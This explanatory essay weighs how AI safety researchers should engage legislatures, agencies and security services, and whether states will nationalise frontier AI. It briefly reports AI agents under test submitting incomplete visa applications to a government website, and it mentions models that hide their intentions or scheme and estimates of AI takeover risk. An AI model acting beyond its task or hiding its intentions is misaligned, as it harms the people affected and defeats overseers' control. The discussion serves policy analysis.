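# How AI safety researchers should engage governments

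## The question, the people involved and how it arose

AI safety is a field of research and advocacy that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing large-scale harm, including human extinction. For most of its history since around 2000, its members focused on technical research and on persuading the companies that build AI, and gave governments far less attention. Since 2023 many more of them have approached legislators, ministers and officials, and they disagree about whether this is a good use of their time. Some expect states to take control of the most powerful AI whatever researchers do. Others doubt that a field of about a thousand people can influence a state, or fear that a government that understands what AI might do will rush to build it.

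Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, including when it is more capable than they are. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people in nearly all intellectual work, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Many people in the field believe that nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligence, and that a company could build one before anyone learns how. Much of what they ask of governments is meant to prevent that, either by slowing developers down or by requiring them to show that their systems are safe.

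### Who the researchers are

"AI safety researcher" covers several occupations. Alignment researchers do the technical work, many of them at frontier developers and others at universities and nonprofits. Evaluators test models for dangerous abilities, at nonprofits such as METR, inside the companies, or for governments. Governance researchers study the laws, treaties and company rules that could constrain AI, mostly from think tanks and universities. Advocates try to get such rules adopted. Both people and organisations move between these roles.

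Few people work on AI safety. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) gives one analyst's estimate of about 300 full-time equivalents in technical work and 100 in non-technical work in 2022, rising to about 600 and 500 in 2025. By this estimate, the non-technical share rose from a quarter to nearly half in three years. That is a clear shift, though "non-technical" is a loose label and by no means all of those 500 deal with governments.

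### The parts of a state

Researchers who say that they want to "talk to the government" could mean any of several bodies with quite different powers.

| State actor | What it can decide |
| --- | --- |
| Legislature | Which duties bind AI developers, what penalties back them, and how much public money goes to testing and research |
| Executive (a president or prime minister, and the ministries) | How to apply the laws, what to buy, which exports to allow, and what to negotiate with other countries |
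| Security services (the military and intelligence agencies) | Which AI systems to use for defence and espionage, and what to keep secret |
| Regulator | Whether a particular company has broken a rule, and what it must then do or pay |
| AI safety institute | Which models to test, for which dangers, and what to advise; such institutes generally cannot block a release |
| Sub-national government (a US state, for example) | Its own rules for companies that do business there, unless a national law overrides them |

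Persuading one of these bodies does not mean persuading the whole government. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have put safety duties on frontier AI developers, but the governor vetoed it.

### Inside and outside engagement

Inside engagement means advising government, testing models for it or working within it, usually in private. In 2023, for example, Malo Bourgon took part in one of the US Senate's AI Insight Forums, a series of meetings between senators and invited experts. Bourgon is chief executive of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. According to MIRI's *Mission and Strategy Update* (2024), Senator Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, opened the session by asking those present for their "p(doom)", the field's slang for the probability that AI ends in catastrophe, and senators and their staff took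 notes.

Outside engagement puts pressure on government through campaigns, the press and voters. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, took this route in March 2023 with an article in *TIME*. He called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on new large training runs (the long computations that produce a new AI model), under an enforced international agreement. MIRI says the article was the magazine's most visited page for a week.

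The same people often both meet politicians and join protests. In February 2026 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, met Senator Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices. The next month Soares spoke at a street protest in San Francisco, which drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. The protesters gathered outside Anthropic's office and addressed their demands to company executives, so the protest put pressure on government only to the extent that politicians noticed it.

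People still disagree about whether the two approaches help or hurt each other. The commentator Anton Leicht, interviewed for Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* in 2026, rejects the idea of a popular movement. He thinks the field's best assets are the credibility of its experts and a vague public sympathy for regulation, and that a badly run movement could ruin both. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First answered that Congress will deal with AI one way or another, and that whichever organised groups take part will shape the result.

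### How governments came to be secondary

The record of the field's early attitudes consists mostly of blog posts, forum comments and statements by organisations. These are good evidence of what their writers believed at the time, but not of whether they were right.

MIRI has been unusually frank about its long history. Its founders set it up in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky concluded that this was wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. From about 2006 to 2012 it worked mainly on building a community of people who cared about extinction risks. In its strategy for 2013, MIRI (2013) announced less public outreach and more mathematics. It doubted that further outreach would achieve much, and it thought that institutes at Oxford and Cambridge could do that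 work with more prestige. Academics were also more receptive to mathematics. A mathematician could work on a clearly stated problem without sharing MIRI's views about AI, and the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers commented on one draft result within hours of MIRI posting it. The plan chose between kinds of research and gave governments no part, though nothing in the document shows that MIRI had considered and rejected working with them.

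Other people joined AI companies or started them. In *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander described how people worried about AI had helped found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and compared the result to a world where oil executives and environmental activists go to the same parties. Readers kept asking him why the field did not press for regulation instead, and he gave three reasons. First, a campaign against AI companies would do the most damage to those capable of shame, which were also the ones that took safety seriously, so firms that cared less would take the lead. Second, American rules would not bind China. Third, the companies paid for safety teams and gave them access to the newest models, and a hostile movement might lose that funding and access.

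Alexander considered government action. He sketched a coalition with trade unions, civil libertarians and conservatives hostile to technology. He also sketched rules that the largest companies might welcome because the rules would shut out smaller rivals. But when he asked people in AI policy what the plan was, they told him that someone else was probably working on it, or that perhaps it was a secret.

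In November 2022 Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez, who were then working on AI strategy, argued in the post *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time* that 40 to 60 per cent of alignment researchers should work on delaying AGI. They thought about 20 per cent were already doing so. They reasoned that a year's delay gives every alignment researcher an extra year, and that the best researchers may be worth more than 50 to 100 times the median one. A middling researcher would therefore do more good by winning time for the best than by doing research. They also argued that time won just before AGI arrives is more valuable, because by then there will be more researchers, who will know more and may have AI assistants to help.

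The authors wanted to persuade the laboratories through better papers, talks, joint conferences and tests that would reveal alarming behaviour in a model. They hardly made a case for going to governments, and said they had "even less experience thinking about interventions that involve the government" than they had with governance specialists.

The post drew a long reply from Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the online forum where it appeared and where much of the field debates. Habryka thought that delaying AI might be the best use of his own time, but that the world would get a lot worse if many people took the advice. He wrote that a community focused on advocacy loses its judgement, and that its members are tempted to exaggerate or lie to gain influence. He thought that telling people how powerful AGI will be mostly makes them want to help build it. He also thought that a general worry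 about safety would not produce good rules. In his view, heavy regulation had not made nuclear plants safer, and a law requiring transparent AI would probably make AI less transparent. He expected that most such efforts would do harm, especially those by people without a detailed understanding of the problem.

Another commenter accepted much of this and was unsure whether even trusted colleagues' efforts did more good than harm, but still thought the field could not leave policy alone, since so much would depend on forces outside technical work. Linch, commenting on the copy that Akash Wasil posted to the Effective Altruism Forum, raised a different objection. Linch reasoned that perhaps 300 people worked on alignment and 30,000 on making AI more capable, so anyone trying to buy time would need to be about a hundred times better at that than at research. Linch offered this as one of two conflicting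 intuitions. The objection applies more to persuading engineers one by one than to persuading legislators, because a law binds every developer at once.

A month later, Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, wrote in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that people who feared extinction from AI had "dismissed and ignored" the option of actively slowing it down. She had collected their reasons in conversation, including that rivals abroad would win the race, that nobody could coordinate the whole world, and that regulators knew too little about advanced AI to regulate it well. She was most bothered that the same people met enormous difficulties in alignment with enormous enthusiasm but treated the difficulties of politics as a reason to stop thinking. She pointed out that societies often hold back valuable technologies out of caution, and gave nuclear energy and human cloning as examples.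 She also warned that she had seen the field through "a one-person window", and that things might look different in Washington.

### The turn of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and over the following year MIRI came to put policy ahead of technical research. Its leaders said they had lost hope in technical work, because the research programme they began in 2017 had "largely failed", in Soares's words, and the newest models were more impressive than some of them had expected. They had also gained some hope in politics, because the public and policymakers had listened to arguments about extinction more readily than MIRI had predicted. Only the response of the public and policymakers is evidence about governments, since losing hope in one plan makes another more attractive even if the other has not improved. MIRI was open about this, and said that its policy work was very unlikely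 to succeed but that every other plan it knew of was even less likely to.

MIRI's new aim was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Failing that, it wanted governments to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project if they later decided they must. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) named "broad public communication and policy change" as the institute's top priority. In May, MIRI (2024) stated its objective more bluntly in its *Communications Strategy*, saying it wanted to convince major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. American tax law limits how much a charity may lobby, so MIRI left some of the advocacy to organisations with a different legal form.

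Lisa Thiergart, a member of MIRI's staff, disagreed in a footnote to the strategy update. She thought that MIRI's advantage lay in research, and that governments' scientific advisers and regulators lacked solid technical arguments more than they lacked public philosophy. She expected that, over the next one to three years, influencing decision-makers in the laboratories would achieve more than regulation.

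The rest of the field did not simply follow MIRI, which is more pessimistic than most organisations. How far the field moved depends partly on what one counts. In 2025 a LessWrong post, *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance and outreach?*, complained that the forum still barely discussed governments. One reader judged 34 per cent of a sample of the forum's AI posts clearly relevant to governance and another 12 per cent possibly relevant. Another reader put the share at 12 to 15 per cent for the same list.

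### Three questions, and what could answer them

These disputes mix three separate questions: whether states will matter to how AI turns out, whether researchers can influence what states do, and whether that influence would lower the risk. Alexander's worry about China concerns how much any one state matters. MIRI changed its mind mainly about whether officials would listen. Habryka was willing to accept that advocates might gain influence, but expected most of them to do damage with it. A researcher needs some confidence on all three questions before giving up technical work for politics, and strong evidence on one does little to answer the others.

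Whether states will matter is partly a matter of fact and partly a forecast. Legal analysis can establish which powers a government already holds over a developer, and economic measurement can show how far developers depend on chips, electricity and public contracts that a government could withhold. Predicting whether officials will use those powers also requires argument, and even a valid argument does not prove its own premises, such as the premise that no great power would leave a decisive weapon in private hands.

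Influence is easier to study directly. An experiment can send a message to one randomly chosen group of officials or voters and compare them with a group that did not receive it. This isolates the message's effect, but usually on opinions in a survey and seldom on votes on a bill. Surveys and counts show how many legislators are worried and which lobbyists they meet, but not what caused the worry. Practitioners know what happens in meetings, but they choose which stories to tell. The 2025 LessWrong post relayed a claim that ControlAI, a campaign group, had emailed British parliamentarians without introductions, obtained 60 meetings and persuaded 20 people to sign a statement on extinction risk. That is evidence of access, but politicians who accept such a meeting may be more sympathetic than their colleagues, and signing a statement carries much less political risk than voting against the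 government.

The effect of engaging governments on risk is the hardest to establish, because it requires knowing what would have happened otherwise. Past cases in which scientists warned their governments of a danger have known outcomes, but they are few, and each differs from AI in ways that could reverse the lesson. What governments have done about AI since 2023 is more directly relevant, but a law that passed after a campaign might have passed without it, and its effect on a superintelligence that does not yet exist is still a matter of argument.

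## Arguments that governments will control advanced AI

Since 2024, several writers have argued that governments will take control of the most powerful AI regardless of what safety researchers do. They disagree about how much control governments will take and how soon. If these writers are even roughly right, a safety plan aimed only at companies could fail when it is most needed.

### Herd's argument

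Seth Herd, who writes about alignment strategy, published *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* in March 2025. He had met some alignment researchers who were certain that government would not step in soon enough to matter, and others who were certain that it would.

1. Governments exist largely to protect national security, and they have tried to control technologies that visibly changed the balance of power. Herd's examples are nuclear weapons, missiles and cryptography.
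2. AGI would matter more than any earlier military technology, except perhaps nuclear weapons, because it could invent new technologies, including weapons, faster than people can.
3. AI is improving fairly steadily, so evidence of its power will build up before AGI arrives. Security officials will notice before elected politicians do.
4. Existing laws, such as those on exporting technology with military uses, are broad enough for officials to threaten a company with prosecution. In a crisis, governments also write new laws.
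5. Officials can begin informally, by asking companies to keep them informed, and tighten their control as AGI looks closer.
6. Governments will therefore probably pursue AGI and try to stop others from getting it.

To illustrate the fifth step, Herd imagines a couple of officials visiting each leading laboratory. They apologise for the bother and say their bosses want to follow the company's progress. They add that they hope the matter never becomes official, since involving Congress or the President would create a public spectacle. The company cooperates because refusing might lead to prosecution.

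Something a little like this happened in 2026, when AI agents that Anthropic was testing submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and head of President Trump's AI task force, said officials had "immediately told Anthropic" to help the organisations affected and prevent a repeat. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026), the task force was still considering whether to make companies report such incidents. Officials were giving instructions before they had settled the rules, though only after the incident.

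Herd warned that he had rushed the post out before a deadline for public comments on US policy and was "not remotely expert in government or law". His list of relevant laws came from two chatbots, Claude 3.7 and GPT-4.5. He pressed both for counterarguments and invited experts to correct him, but premise 4 needs better support than this. He also left open whether governments would act in time to limit the number of AGI projects, and whether government control would be good.

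The first premise is decent evidence that states will try to control AGI, but much weaker evidence that they will succeed. By Herd's own account, governments slowed the spread of nuclear weapons dramatically and of missile technology moderately, but failed to control cryptography. A trained model is more like cryptography than like uranium because it is a file that people can copy, although training a new one takes a great many specialised chips.

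### How far control might go

Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of Convergence Analysis, a research group, had already described a gradual version in *Soft Nationalization* (2024). They start from American companies' lead in AI, the military value of advanced AI, and the US government's determination to stay ahead of its rivals. They conclude that the government will increase its control over the companies as security worries grow, mostly without taking ownership. They say they are predicting this, not recommending it.

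They think a full takeover is unlikely. Microsoft, Google and Meta were each worth more than a trillion dollars when they wrote, and the companies had built their AI laboratories into the rest of their businesses. Seizing the laboratories would start a huge legal and political fight, and American policymakers tend to credit private competition for the country's lead. The government could meet its security aims more easily with some of the thirteen groups of levers the post lists. In one scenario, set in 2029, intelligence agencies learn that China is developing swarms of autonomous drones. The US government responds by requiring security clearances for key researchers, putting its representatives on company boards and introducing permits for advanced chips.

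A commenter named Akash objected that these obstacles matter only while officials see AI as an ordinary technology, and that a government very worried about superintelligence would find a way around them. A co-author replied that ownership adds little once a government controls the uses it cares about. The co-author also thought officials might take three to five years to become as worried as AI researchers, and would use some of the weaker levers in the meantime. Both expected more state control and disagreed mainly about how far it would go.

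Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted a much more abrupt change in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected the mood in Washington to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027. He thought some form of government AGI project would be under way by 2027 or 2028, and that only the timing was uncertain. He compared this to early 2020, when American officials played down Covid and then, within weeks, the country shut down and Congress appropriated more than a tenth of GDP. In his scenario, the laboratories might merge more or less voluntarily and work for the Pentagon as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

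*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) notes that a commission that advises Congress on China has formally recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AGI, so the idea has support beyond Silicon Valley. But by early December 2026 the leading laboratories were still separate private companies. Aschenbrenner also had a commercial reason to make AGI sound close, though that does not make his forecast wrong. He launched an AGI investment fund alongside the essay, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*.

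*AGI and World Government* (2026), a work-in-progress note from the research organisation Forethought, argues that a state could coerce any company developing AGI because the state starts with far more force, can monitor the company, and can seize it, or threaten to, once it is clearly becoming extremely powerful. The argument shows that a state could win a confrontation, provided that officials recognise the danger before the company has used AGI to overtake them.

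Government involvement can range from a polite visit to outright ownership, and each step would affect a safety team differently. The effects in the last column are inferences from the powers involved.

| Step | What the state does | What changes for a safety team |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Informal contact | Officials ask questions and make requests, with the law in the background | Managers may answer to someone the team never meets |
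| Reporting and testing | Developers disclose incidents and large training runs, and give officials early access to models | The team's test results acquire a second audience |
| Permission | Officials approve training runs, releases or customers | The team has to convince an agency as well as its managers |
| Close integration | The state requires clearances, classifies research and places officials inside the company | Some colleagues lose access, and the team can no longer publish everything |
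| State-run project | Laboratories merge under contract, or the state takes most of the computing power | The team gets new managers and must pass vetting to stay |
| Ownership | The state buys a stake or the whole company | The state may choose the people who set safety policy |

A state might skip steps or take them in another order. A ten per cent shareholding, for instance, could give it less control than requiring developers to hold a licence for training. A state could also run its own project without buying a company. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests that the US government might use its emergency powers over industry to take the computing power needed for frontier training, which would leave private developers unable to compete.

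*Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a June 2026 analysis in the Cairo Review, argues that soft nationalization is already under way in the United States. Its main evidence is that the government temporarily restricted Fable 5, a model that Anthropic had judged ready for release. The analysis expects China to rely on "state steering" through procurement, licensing and the allocation of computing power, because seizing a laboratory could drive away the researchers who make it valuable.

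### What goes wrong when a plan leaves states out

Many safety plans end with persuading the head of a laboratory. Larsen and colleagues' 2022 proposal to buy time, for example, depended on changing minds inside the companies. If an agency decides which models may be trained, the views of people inside the companies matter much less, and the trust a safety team has built with its chief executive over years does not transfer to an official who has met neither of them.

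Governments may also take control in the middle of an emergency. Forethought expects a government to take over a successful private AGI project in any case, but to do so hastily and without other countries. Aschenbrenner thinks a government that stepped in at the very end would cause far more chaos than one that had spent a couple of years preparing. The Fable 5 dispute showed similar problems on a small scale. In the Cairo Review's account, cloud providers, laboratories, intelligence agencies and the White House improvised a decision, and afterwards it was still unclear who had the authority to hold back a model. Much about the episode remains secret or disputed, so it supports only the conclusion that the US government had no settled procedure for such decisions in mid-2026.

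Herd points out that telling a government how powerful AGI could be is different from telling it that AGI might escape control. Security officials can hear the first message from companies, generals and rival states, but few people besides safety researchers have much reason to press the second. According to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are 'Realities' Of The AI Race*, Clayton named China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as competitors in AI after his task force's first meeting and said "We need to stay ahead of them". The task force's remit also includes biosecurity and civil liberties, and its vice chairs include the head of the Federal Trade Commission, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. But Cheng and Katzke expect Washington to avoid slowing its own research unless an international agreement also binds China, and talk of a race makes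 such an agreement harder to reach.

A pause that binds only companies would leave military programmes running. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, a LessWrong post, makes this objection to the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause, and adds that such a pause would shift AI development towards the bodies that face the least public scrutiny. The objection does not apply to MIRI's proposal that major powers shut down frontier development everywhere. The post proposes that states publish their alignment methods before secrecy sets in, arguing that these methods protect everyone and give rivals almost no advantage. It concedes that some methods also make models more capable, but it may still underestimate the downside of publication, because a military that can trust its AI will use it for more things.

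Successful alignment could create a problem, because a system that reliably obeys a company will reliably obey the state if the state replaces the company's governing board. In an earlier short post, *Governments will take control of AGI before it's ASI, right?* (2024), Herd predicted that developers would build AI that follows instructions, because this is easier than giving it good values. Forethought similarly expects a project's governing board to have final authority over how its AI behaves. Developers can train a model to refuse certain orders, but whoever controls the model can retrain it. In early 2026 Anthropic tried to rule out using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon objected to a supplier having such a veto.

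### The case against, and the replies

Very fast progress would defeat Herd's third premise. If AI went from useful to overwhelming within months, officials might not understand what was happening before a company became too strong to restrain. Herd accepts this but thinks progress would have to be extremely fast to outrun a fully motivated government with jurisdiction over the company's staff and leaders.

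Legislatures seem slow to act so far. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested that the government should be able to block training runs and releases. Eleven weeks after his first essay calling for oversight, there were still no new laws, according to an Axios report republished by Ya Libnan as *AI leaders beg* (2026). The restriction on Fable 5 shows that the executive branch can act without waiting for Congress. Fast progress is therefore a better reason to doubt that legislation will arrive in time than to doubt that presidents and agencies will intervene.

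Governments also have few people who understand frontier AI. In 2024 Herd agreed that politicians might miss its implications until it was too late, but said, without offering evidence, that there was "no way" everyone in national security would. A better reply is that states can hire the experts they lack, and Aschenbrenner's project would keep the laboratories' own researchers. Officials could still give orders without understanding AI, though they might give foolish ones or rely heavily on a company's advice.

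Companies might control the state instead. A commenter on Herd's 2024 post argued that technology firms can sway elections through the news and posts they show voters, and that they run the networks officials would have to use to plan a takeover. Herd answered that this might be true of Google and Meta but not of OpenAI or Anthropic, which own no media, and that officials could use existing security law without planning anything in secret. He did not address ordinary lobbying, which requires only money and access.

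Politicians may prefer to leave companies alone. Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), treats demands for central control as a familiar reaction to every major technological revolution. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that only large firms can afford. Herd would probably say that such attitudes will change once officials grasp what AGI is. He may be right, but this makes his prediction hard to test, since anyone can explain a government's inaction by saying that its officials do not yet believe in AGI.

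Research could also continue in countries that the controlling government cannot reach. Companies would find it hard to move there. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that the US government could block transfers of money, equipment and trained models abroad without asking Congress. But blocking transfers would not affect laboratories that are already foreign or models that anyone can download. Herd regards uncontrolled spread as the most likely way for state control to fail, because preventing it would require every government with a capable laboratory to cooperate. The Cairo Review adds that each new American restriction makes freely available Chinese models more attractive to users elsewhere. This objection seems the hardest to answer. It weakens the claim that any one state will control AGI, though not the claim that American researchers will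 come under American control.

### One team's plan under three arrangements

Suppose ten alignment researchers at an American frontier developer have a five-part plan. They are designing a test to detect when a model hides its intentions, and they need the newest unreleased models to do it. Their chief executive has promised to delay any release that fails the test. They publish their methods so that rivals can use them. They help write the rules the model follows, including a rule against assisting mass surveillance. Finally, they have an understanding with safety teams at two rival companies that all three firms will stop large training runs if any of them sees a particular warning sign.

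| Part of the plan | Continued private control | Close state oversight | State-run project |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test for hidden intentions | Continues while managers allow access | Continues, and officials may ask for the results | Continues if the new managers want it and the researchers pass vetting |
| Promise to delay a release | Lasts as long as the chief executive keeps it | Binds the company, while officials may press for delay or for early military use | Lapses, because the chief executive no longer decides |
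| Publishing methods | The company decides | Officials may keep some work secret | Mostly stops, though earlier papers stay public |
| Rules for the model | The company writes them | Government customers ask for exceptions | The state writes them |
| Joint stop with rivals | Depends on trust between competitors | Could gain legal force, or fail if officials fear losing a race | Becomes pointless between merged companies and leaves out other countries |

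The test has the best chance of surviving, because anyone who wants to control a powerful model can use it. But the team may have less time to finish it. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* estimates that pooling computing power in one organisation would alone bring larger models forward by about a year. Aschenbrenner hopes that a unified project could use part of its lead to work on safety, but the people running it would decide whether to do so.

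The team can make parts of the plan more robust with little effort. It can turn the chief executive's promise into a written procedure specifying which results should delay which decisions, so that an official who has never met the researchers could adopt it. It can publish its general methods now, before anyone has the power to classify them. A few members can find out whether they would qualify for a security clearance. These steps would also help under private control, since chief executives leave and change their minds.

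The model's rules and the joint stop are harder to preserve. Keeping the ban on mass surveillance in force after a takeover would require a law or a contract that the government accepts, and extending the stop to other countries would require an agreement between governments. The team cannot obtain either from inside the company, so someone would have to persuade the state.

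## Arguments over whether persuading governments lowers the risk

A safety team that persuades its government to take AGI seriously cannot choose what the government does next. Officials might require every developer to run the team's test for hidden intentions, or they might tell the team's company to hurry. People disagree mostly about which response is more likely and how much good or harm each would do.

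### Safety measures that nobody enforces

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie runs CeSIA, a French think tank that briefs officials on AI risk. He made the case for persuasion in mid-2026 in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*. He argues that developers already know of many measures that would reduce the danger, but competition keeps them from adopting them. Only governments can make all developers act at once, and governments will not do so until the people who run them believe in the danger. He thinks few do. He concludes that an extra hour spent convincing officials achieves more than an extra hour of research.

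Segerie's evidence that measures go unused is fairly good. SaferAI, a nonprofit that grades companies on how they manage risk, gave its highest score, 35 per cent, to Anthropic. A company that copied the best practice of every rival would have scored 59 per cent, so companies could have improved a lot without any new ideas. But even that company would have fallen well short of SaferAI's standard, which limits the argument. His other main example is screening orders for synthetic DNA, which could stop someone from buying the materials to start a pandemic. Officials already knew of this measure and approved of it, since the US government's AI Action Plan mentioned it, but it was still not compulsory when he wrote.

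Segerie also quotes Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on keeping untrustworthy AI under control. Shlegeris thinks that about 40 measures, "none of which seem that hard", would probably remove much of the problem, but he has become far more pessimistic about how many of them companies will carry out. A reader recalled that Shlegeris was talking about AI of roughly human ability, not superintelligence. Segerie accepts that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, but answers that tests, audits and incident reports would at least reveal when existing methods begin to fail.

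Companies voluntarily let outsiders examine some of their work. *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the limits METR, a nonprofit that tests models, faced when it prepared a report on the risks at several developers. METR's staff could not ask open questions such as how a company trained its models. Company lawyers and press officers reviewed the answers, and the companies decided what to redact. For months, only a small group inside METR could discuss all the information. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, writes in *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform* that more outside auditing and public risk assessment are a bare minimum before anyone trusts companies' own safety policies.

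A law would give auditors more power, but Segerie concedes that passing one is not enough. He thinks the European Union has barely enforced its Digital Services Act against social media companies, and he fears the same for its AI Act. He therefore wants to convince 100 to 1,000 people, including the advisers who draft laws, the officials who enforce them and the journalists who report on them. He measures political will by how far such people have moved along a scale, from knowing that serious people are worried, to being convinced themselves, to pushing for safety, to doing so even when they have to give something up.

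Segerie cites a count of about 3.6 researchers for every advocate in American AI governance. He would prefer equal numbers, or even three advocates for every researcher. The count shows that advocacy is scarce, but not that more of it would work. Segerie admits that he has an interest in the conclusion, because his organisation does advocacy.

### One forecaster's numbers

Segerie uses estimates by Greenblatt to show how much political will might matter. Greenblatt ranks possible futures by how hard the world tries to make AI safe. In "Plan D", roughly the present situation, perhaps ten people in each company are trying to implement safety measures. In "Plan A", governments agree to slow AI down and enforce the agreement. Segerie reports that Greenblatt first estimated the risk of an AI takeover at about 45 per cent under Plan D and 7 per cent under Plan A.

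Greenblatt commented under the post that he now expected a "significantly smaller" reduction, depending on how well governments carried out the plan and how focused their political will was. Segerie reads his newer estimate for Plan A as about 19 per cent. On that reading, the relative reduction fell from 84 per cent to 58 per cent. That is still large, but Greenblatt changed his estimate this much within about a year without any experiment to prompt it.

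These figures are Greenblatt's judgement and are not based on a data set. He has a good record on shorter-term questions. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026) that Greenblatt came second among 413 entries in a contest to forecast AI progress in 2025. But nobody has a record of forecasting AI takeovers, and a contest that ends within a year cannot test such forecasts.

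In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2040*, a scenario based on a version of Plan A and produced with Greenblatt's help. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and each country regulates its own companies and checks what the other is doing. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) calls the scenario a wish list and points out that it has the United States make only good choices. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, says in the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that people are more likely than not to lose control of AI if the present race continues. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of the interview, he and his co-writers give something like Plan A a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening, and he puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15 per cent even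 if it does. That 15 per cent is close to Greenblatt's figure, but the two men worked on the same project, so their agreement adds little evidence.

All these numbers describe what would happen if governments acted well. They don't show what governments would do once persuaded that AI matters.

### "AI is powerful" and "AI may be uncontrollable"

Segerie wants officials to understand that superintelligence is possible and could arrive within a few years, that companies cannot reliably control it, that AI could speed up its own development, and that nobody else is dealing with the problem. A minister who remembers only that superintelligence is possible and near has a strong reason to build it before a rival does.

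Segerie's experience suggests that this can happen. In 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed governments with its ability to break into computer systems. The officials Segerie met took cyberattacks more seriously afterwards, but their concern mostly did not extend to other AI risks. In the EU he saw a "big push for sovereignty", meaning European control over the technology, while safety seemed to become even less of a priority. This is one advocate's impression, but it is worth some weight because it goes against the case he is making.

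One reply is that another briefing on AI's power will change little, because governments are already subsidising chips and data centres and buying AI for their armies. Such a briefing would probably add little to their general enthusiasm for AI. The reply is less convincing about AGI, because a government that wants a thriving AI industry may still not have considered a crash programme to build a decisive weapon.

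Telling officials about loss of control does not guarantee caution either. They may decide to build AGI first and be careful near the end, or fear a rival's AGI more than their own. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, one commenter argued that the United States and China would each benefit from cheating on an agreement, however dangerous they thought AI was. The commenter said that if they became more afraid, they would agree on a lower limit and then cheat on that. Another commenter answered that countries sometimes keep their word even when they would gain by breaking it. The Soviet Union, however, secretly went on developing biological weapons after signing a treaty that banned them.

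Inspection is better than trusting governments to keep their word. Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99 per cent of the computing power used for AI sits in large data centres that countries could declare and check. Inspection would work less well if researchers found a way to build superintelligence with far less computing power. Each government would then have to refuse to run such a system even though its rival could be running one unnoticed. A commenter on the scenario observed that this requires much deeper conviction than signing the agreement did. Officials would have to believe that a superintelligence built by their own country would endanger their own country, and they would not learn that from a warning about what China might do with AI.

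### Rules that miss their purpose

Critics of regulation doubt that governments would write the rules safety researchers want. Voters reward politicians for benefits that arrive soon and close to home, but most victims of a global catastrophe would be foreigners or people not yet born. Organised groups are also better than the general public at shaping laws to suit themselves. At a US Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted an old warning by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, and suggested that Altman might have had the effect on jobs in mind. Other senators asked about payments to local newspapers and musicians.

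But Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley later introduced a bill that would require developers to test their most advanced systems for loss of control before release, and penalize those that did not. Segerie notes that Hawley did this while his own party's administration was taking the opposite approach. The bill shows that politicians can move from a familiar worry to an unfamiliar one, though it does not show what changed the two senators' minds, and they cannot pass a law on their own.

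Environmental law is a more troubling example for the critics to cite. The National Environmental Policy Act, which dates from the environmental movement's most successful years, makes American agencies study a project's effects before approving it. Opponents of wind farms and railways now use these studies to delay them. The comparison with AI is weaker here, since delay defeats the purpose of a wind farm but is what many safety researchers want for AI. The comparison is stronger for exemptions, because governments strictly limited civilian nuclear power while racing to build nuclear weapons, and they could treat AI the same way. A partial reply is that military AI draws heavily on commercial research, so slowing the companies would also slow the armies, at least until the state replaced that research with its own.

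Even a well-meaning agency might fail to slow dangerous research. One commenter on *AI 2040* imagined an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a technique that makes its model slightly smarter. Academics complain to the American AI safety institute, which has 200 staff, 50 of whom joined out of concern that an ocean data centre was harming fish. By the time the institute has finished talking to its Indian counterpart, European and American firms have copied the technique. Months later there are signs that the technique makes models more inclined to scheme, but the president is busy with a war. The commenter expected that governments could not slow research by more than half by regulating techniques, and trusted them far more to control chips, chip factories and the machines inside those factories. Kokotajlo replied that dismantling the supply of AI chips might be as good as Plan A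 or better, but worried that it would give a secret project a bigger advantage. If the commenter is right, researchers should ask governments to regulate things that inspectors can count, such as chips.

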